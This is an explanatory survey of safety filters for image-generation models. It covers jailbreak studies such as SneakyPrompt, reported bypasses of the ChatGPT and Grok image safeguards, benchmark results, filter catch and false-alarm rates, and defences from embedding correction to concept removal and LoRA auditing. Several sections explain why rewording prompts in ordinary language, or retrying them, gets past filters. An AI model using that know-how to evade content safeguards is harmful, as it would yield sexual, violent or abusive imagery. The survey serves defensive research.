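Simpler filters remain vulnerable. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) tested SneakyPrompt and four other attacks on an early version of Stable Diffusion, using an automatic judge to check each picture for prohibited content. All five increased the share of prohibited pictures that got past the two image filters tested, including the CLIP-based classifier from the original study. This supports the original finding with a better measure of content, at least for filters that work alone.

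Yang and colleagues also expected their method to work on models with safeguards inside the model, but they did not test this. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay and Semantic-Preserving Prompt Rewriting* (2024) tested SneakyPrompt on six such models and found that it worked much better on some than on others, with success rates for nudity ranging from about 2% to 47%.

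## How well do filters hold in 2026, and what makes them stronger?

SneakyPrompt tested only one commercial service, DALL·E 2, which was simpler than today's. OpenAI now builds image generation into ChatGPT, where a chat model reads the request first and can refuse it. According to the security company Malwarebytes, OpenAI's safety documentation describes text classifiers that should block harmful requests and a reasoning model that checks the output. An attacker has to get the same request past all of these.

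Extra layers help most when they make different mistakes. Three checks that each miss 20% of prohibited requests would together miss only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if their errors were independent. In practice, an innocent-sounding request may mislead both the chat model and the text classifiers, since they process the same words. The image check examines the generated image, so its errors are more likely to be independent. False alarms also add up, because a harmless request has to pass every layer.

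### Failures in commercial services

In May 2026 Mindgard, a British AI security company, sent OpenAI a report on ChatGPT's image safeguards, and the BBC made the findings public in June. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026), which summarises the BBC's story, reports that short, innocent-looking instructions had led ChatGPT to produce sexual and graphically violent pictures. People had originally written such prompts for fun. OpenAI replied that it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reports that, according to Mindgard's researchers, small changes to the wording still worked. One would expect this if each fix moves the filter's boundary only a little.

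A month later, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the technique also worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, with a prompt that never explicitly asked for such content. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard answered that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

Both accounts can be true. If a prompt worked on 5% of attempts, someone who tried it ten times would have about a 60% chance of seeing only refusals, while someone who tried it fifty times would have about a 92% chance of at least one success. Mindgard's demonstrations show that the safeguards can fail, but without a count of attempts, nobody can tell how often.

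In October, Ars Technica covered a study of recent OpenAI and Google image models by the company White Circle. According to gen-ai.news' summary of that coverage, *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026), the researchers could get nude pictures from both companies' models with some consistency. The summary gives no success rate, and neither company had said what it would change.

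Some failures may not require an adversarial prompt. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, reports a repeat of a spring test of six image generators. It found real safety improvements at only one company. If a service accepts a plain request for a fake election picture, the problem is what the provider chose to block, and making the filter resistant to rewording would not help.

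### What the benchmarks measured

*RT2I-Bench* (Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent benchmark figure: the most effective attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on most of the models tested. However, its definition of success includes pictures that merely fail to match the prompt, so the 60% figure covers more than prohibited content getting through. Of the strong adversarial prompts collected, 1,439 produce mismatched or attacker-chosen pictures and 173, or about one in nine, produce toxic ones.

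*T2I-RiskyPrompt* focuses on prohibited content, with 6,432 prompts in 14 categories that range from explicit pornography to company logos. The researchers ran the candidate prompts through two models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and discarded those that did not produce the intended content. They then tested eight open-weight models without filters, generating two pictures per prompt and counting the prompt as successful if either picture was prohibited. This rule raises the success rates, because a prompt that works half the time on a single picture succeeds 75% of the time with two.

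Average success ranged from 77.4% for PixArt, an older model, to 92.3% for Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers conclude that more capable models tend to be riskier because they follow instructions better. Their selection of prompts favours this result, since Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX were already known to draw what the prompts described. But the selection probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because HiDream, a capable model that wasn't used to select the prompts, reached 90.3%.

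Jin and colleagues measured the filters themselves, including how often they block harmless material. Their prompt test used 10,000 harmless prompts from real users and 5,750 prohibited ones, 2,000 of them adversarial. Their image test used 6,000 harmless and 5,439 prohibited images, all AI-generated and labelled by people.

| Filter | What it checks | Prohibited items caught | Harmless items blocked |
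|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Prompt | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| Text classifier | Prompt | 83.5% | 14.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Prompt | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompt | 84.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, given examples | Prompt | 76.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt | 90.8% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, given examples | Prompt | 86.7% | 28.7% |
| CLIP-based image classifier | Image | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Image | 4.0% | 0.3% |
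| GPT-4o | Image | 86.4% | 2.9% |

No prompt filter in the table has both a high catch rate and few false alarms. GPT-4o caught the most prohibited prompts but also blocked more than half of the harmless ones, which no provider could accept. The moderation service scored low partly because the test was so broad. The service caught about 70% of sexual prompts but only 5% of those that infringed copyright, which it was presumably never meant to detect.

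How well a word list works depends heavily on how closely it matches the test prompts. Jin and colleagues' list caught fewer than one prohibited prompt in six. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a word list cut the success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 79.0% to 11.9%, better than any other single filter. But the researchers had written that list specifically for the benchmark's 14 categories, and a provider's list would have to catch prompts its writers had not seen.

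### How the judge changes a success rate

An attack's measured success rate depends on who or what decides which pictures count as prohibited, and that choice can matter more than the attack. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 pictures, of which 500 are prohibited. Based on Jin and colleagues' error rates for image checkers, GPT-4o would flag 432 of the prohibited pictures and mistakenly flag about 15 of the harmless ones, for a success rate of 45%. For the same pictures, Q16, an older classifier that many studies use, would give a rate of 24%, and OpenAI's moderation service would give 2%.

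When an attack seldom works, most of the judge's mistakes are harmless pictures flagged as prohibited. If only 10 of the 1,000 pictures were prohibited, GPT-4o would flag about 37, most of them harmless. A low success rate measured by an automatic judge therefore needs a human check, which Jin and colleagues carried out.

Using the same model as both filter and judge is also a poor idea. If the model misses a prohibited picture as a filter, it will usually miss it again as a judge, so the measured attack success rate would be close to zero however bad the filter was. For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, annotators wrote down which visible element makes each prompt's picture prohibited, so the judge, a fairly small model with 3 billion parameters, only has to decide whether that element is present. It was right 91.8% of the time. A filter in a real service cannot work this way, because nobody has described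 the prohibited element in advance.

### From nonsense words to ordinary wording

Invented words and odd strings were a natural way around word lists, but they seem to be a handicap against newer filters. Jin and colleagues' adversarial prompts came in two versions, one with nonsense strings and one from which the attack's developers had removed everything not in a dictionary. GPT-4o-mini caught 98.5% of the first and 87.9% of the second. It caught 89.8% of ordinary sexual prompts, close to the figure for the second version, so the nonsense mainly made the prompts more conspicuous. A word list caught about 13% of each version.

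*T2I-RiskyPrompt* found the same division on Stable Diffusion 1.4. An attack that builds nonsense words worked well against the word list but worst against the text classifier, probably because the altered prompt's embedding was still close to the prohibited meaning. Attacks that used a language model to reword the prompt in ordinary language did much better against the classifier.

Filters are therefore now vulnerable mainly to ordinary wording, which is consistent with the success of Mindgard's innocent-looking instructions. A rule that permits only English words barely slowed SneakyPrompt, and it does nothing against prompts worded this way. But the further a reworded prompt moves from its original meaning, the less likely the picture is to show what the attacker wanted. This probably explains why so few of the reworded prompts in Jin and colleagues' tests yielded harmful pictures.

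### Language-model filters and image classifiers

A language-model filter receives a prompt and a written policy, and judges whether the prompt violates the policy. A provider can change the policy by editing the text. Adding a few worked examples to the instructions helps reduce false alarms. For GPT-4o-mini, the examples halved the share of harmless prompts blocked but lowered the share of prohibited prompts caught by about seven percentage points.

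Models that can read images can also filter pictures. GPT-4o scored 86.4%, well above the 53.5% of the best conventional image classifier in the comparison. But these models can be slow. LlavaGuard, an open-weight model built for this purpose, took 12.6 seconds per picture, while the CLIP-based classifiers took about a fifth of a second. OpenAI has released far stronger models since GPT-4o, so a filter built today may do considerably better.

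Conventional image classifiers remain useful for the subjects they were trained on. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a CLIP-based classifier for sexual content cut the success rate for explicit pornography from 97.6% to 17.2%, but for weapons and fighting only from 84.6% to 81.6%. Combining this classifier with Q16, the word list and a text classifier brought the average over all categories down to 8.9%. The filter comparison includes no harmless prompts, so it is unknown how many of them the combination would block. For a different pairing, GPT-4o-mini on the prompt and the CLIP-based classifier on the picture, Jin and colleagues' figures suggest that about 17% of harmless requests would be blocked if the two filters' errors were independent.

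None of these tests shows how well the filters would hold against an attacker who had prepared for them. Jin and colleagues took their 2,000 adversarial prompts from an existing collection, whose developers had not designed the prompts to target GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. An attacker with access to the filter could try different wordings until one passed.

### Correcting the prompt's embedding

A provider can also alter a suspicious prompt instead of refusing it. Zhang, He and Chen (2024), in *SteerDiff*, place a small network between the text encoder and the image generator. It examines the embeddings of single words and of short phrases, since "screw you" is hostile although neither word is. When it finds a prohibited concept, it moves that part of the prompt towards a safe counterpart, for example from "a man got killed" towards "a man got saved". If e is the original embedding, the corrected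 one is

e′ = εWe + (1 − ε)e

where W is a matrix that Zhang and colleagues trained on pairs of unsafe and safe phrases, and ε, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. With e = (1, 0), We = (0, 1) and ε = 0.75, the result is (0.25, 0.75), most of the way to the safe phrase.

On I2P, a public collection of 4,703 risky prompts, the share of inappropriate pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 30.2% to 4.5%. The success rates of four existing attacks fell to between 7.5% and about 29%. The loss of quality was small. The match between picture and prompt, measured by CLIP, dropped from 0.81 to 0.78, and the FID was the second best of the five defences compared.

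Some of these numbers need caution. The team gives SneakyPrompt's success rate without a defence as 69.35%, exactly the bypass rate that Yang and colleagues published for re-used prompts against the default filter. If the team copied that figure, it doesn't measure what the pictures showed, and the drop to 7.5% compares two different measures. For sexual prompts in I2P, the paper also reports two rates with *SteerDiff* in place, 16.33% and 6.89%, against the same starting rate, without explaining the difference.

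False alarms may be more common than they appear. The network flagged 99.77% of the I2P prompts, which Zhang and colleagues count as near-perfect accuracy. But when Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, they judged 36.3% of the prompts harmless or irrelevant to image safety, and the network must have flagged most of those too. It scored 99.9% accuracy on harmless prompts, but those were plain captions of everyday photographs, which are easy to tell from risky prompts. Its training data also included captions from the same source.

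Zhang and colleagues ran the four attacks with the attack developers' standard settings. They did not test an attacker who knew of the correction and could look for wordings that the network doesn't flag.

### Removing concepts from the generator

The defences described so far leave the generator able to draw prohibited pictures. Concept removal, which matters most for open-weight models, changes the generator's weights so that a prohibited phrase no longer produces the corresponding picture.

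*T2I-RiskyPrompt* compared several such methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. TRCE was the most effective against pornography, cutting the success rate of pornographic prompts from 97.6% to 3.2% with little loss of image quality (an FID of 12.1 on harmless prompts), but the rate for illegal activities was still 40.1%. MACE did better on violence (1.1%) and illegal activities (15.3%), but it had worse image quality (an FID of 36.5) and its images matched their prompts noticeably less well. Part of MACE's apparent safety may come from this damage, since a model that follows prompts poorly is also less likely to produce the harmful content they describe.

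These rates are for plain prompts, and concept removal can be much less effective under attack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the method from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* only reduced one attack's success rate from 95.7% to 87.3%. The model no longer responded as before to the usual phrases, but other inputs could still draw out much of what it had learned.

Adversarial training is meant to close these remaining routes. During removal, a search looks for inputs that bring the concept back, and the next round trains the model to resist them. Of two such methods, RACE lowered the share of inappropriate pictures from I2P's sexual prompts from 46.3% to 10.2%, and AdvUnlearn lowered it to 21.1%. The older method without adversarial training lowered it to 37.5%. RACE had the best result in that comparison, ahead of *SteerDiff*. Zhang and colleagues did not test RACE or AdvUnlearn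 against the four attacks or report either method's image quality. Adversarial training also takes computing time, and it prepares a model mainly for the kinds of attack that the search can find.

Developers can instead keep the concept out of the training data, as Stability AI did after 2022. To prevent child sexual abuse material, some have proposed removing all pictures of children. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), an announcement from the German research centre CISPA, describes a study led by its researcher Ana-Maria Cretu which suggests that this offers only limited protection. The study, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, found that the best method detected 94% of children in pictures. If 5% of a billion training pictures showed children, it would miss three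 million of them.

Cretu's team then trained models on filtered data and tested whether they could still be made to generate the missing concept, using a child wearing glasses as a legal stand-in. Unlike most of the work above, this study assumed attackers who deliberately try to get around the defence. Some can only change the prompt, while others can fine-tune the model because its weights are public.

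### Auditing a model without generating pictures

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lets people train a model further with little computing power. It stores a small set of changes to the model's weights in a file that users can share. Platforms that host these files need to know which ones adapt a model to produce child sexual abuse material. They can't test the files by generating images, because even attempting to produce such material is illegal in the United States and several other countries, whatever the purpose.

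Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, developed a test that stops short of a picture. It gives the adapted model random noise and no prompt, and lets it take its usual denoising steps while recording the activity in the middle of the network. Nothing ever decodes the result into an image. If H(ν) is the activity for one noise sample ν, averaged over the steps, the model's signature is the average over m samples:

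Φ = (H(ν₁) + H(ν₂) + … + H(νₘ)) / m

The team used 1,024 samples per model. A classifier trained on the signatures of known harmful and harmless adaptations then predicts whether a new one is harmful. This works because an adaptation shifts the model's internal activity in a direction that depends on what the adaptation was trained to draw.

For a controlled test, the researchers trained 1,000 adaptations on adult pornography and 1,000 on harmless pictures, varying the data and training settings so that the classifier couldn't rely on incidental traces. Classifiers that read the raw weights sometimes scored higher, but the team found that they did so partly by recognising particular datasets, which would not help with a new one. The team also obtained adaptations for child sexual abuse material through authorised organisations, and Zewe reports in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal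 AI-generated content* that the method was 100% accurate on these.

The researchers still want to test a larger set of models. On a large platform with 200,000 new adaptations a month, even a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 2,000 files. The test covers only adaptations trained directly on the prohibited material, so a user could evade it by combining several files that each pass. The team tried one form of deliberate evasion, rescaling the weights, and the method still worked.

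*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) proposes a test that needs less computation because it does not run the model. The test extracts each layer's main direction of change from the adaptation's file and uses these directions to infer what the adaptation learned to draw. It works across datasets and base models, and a platform could run it without a graphics processor.
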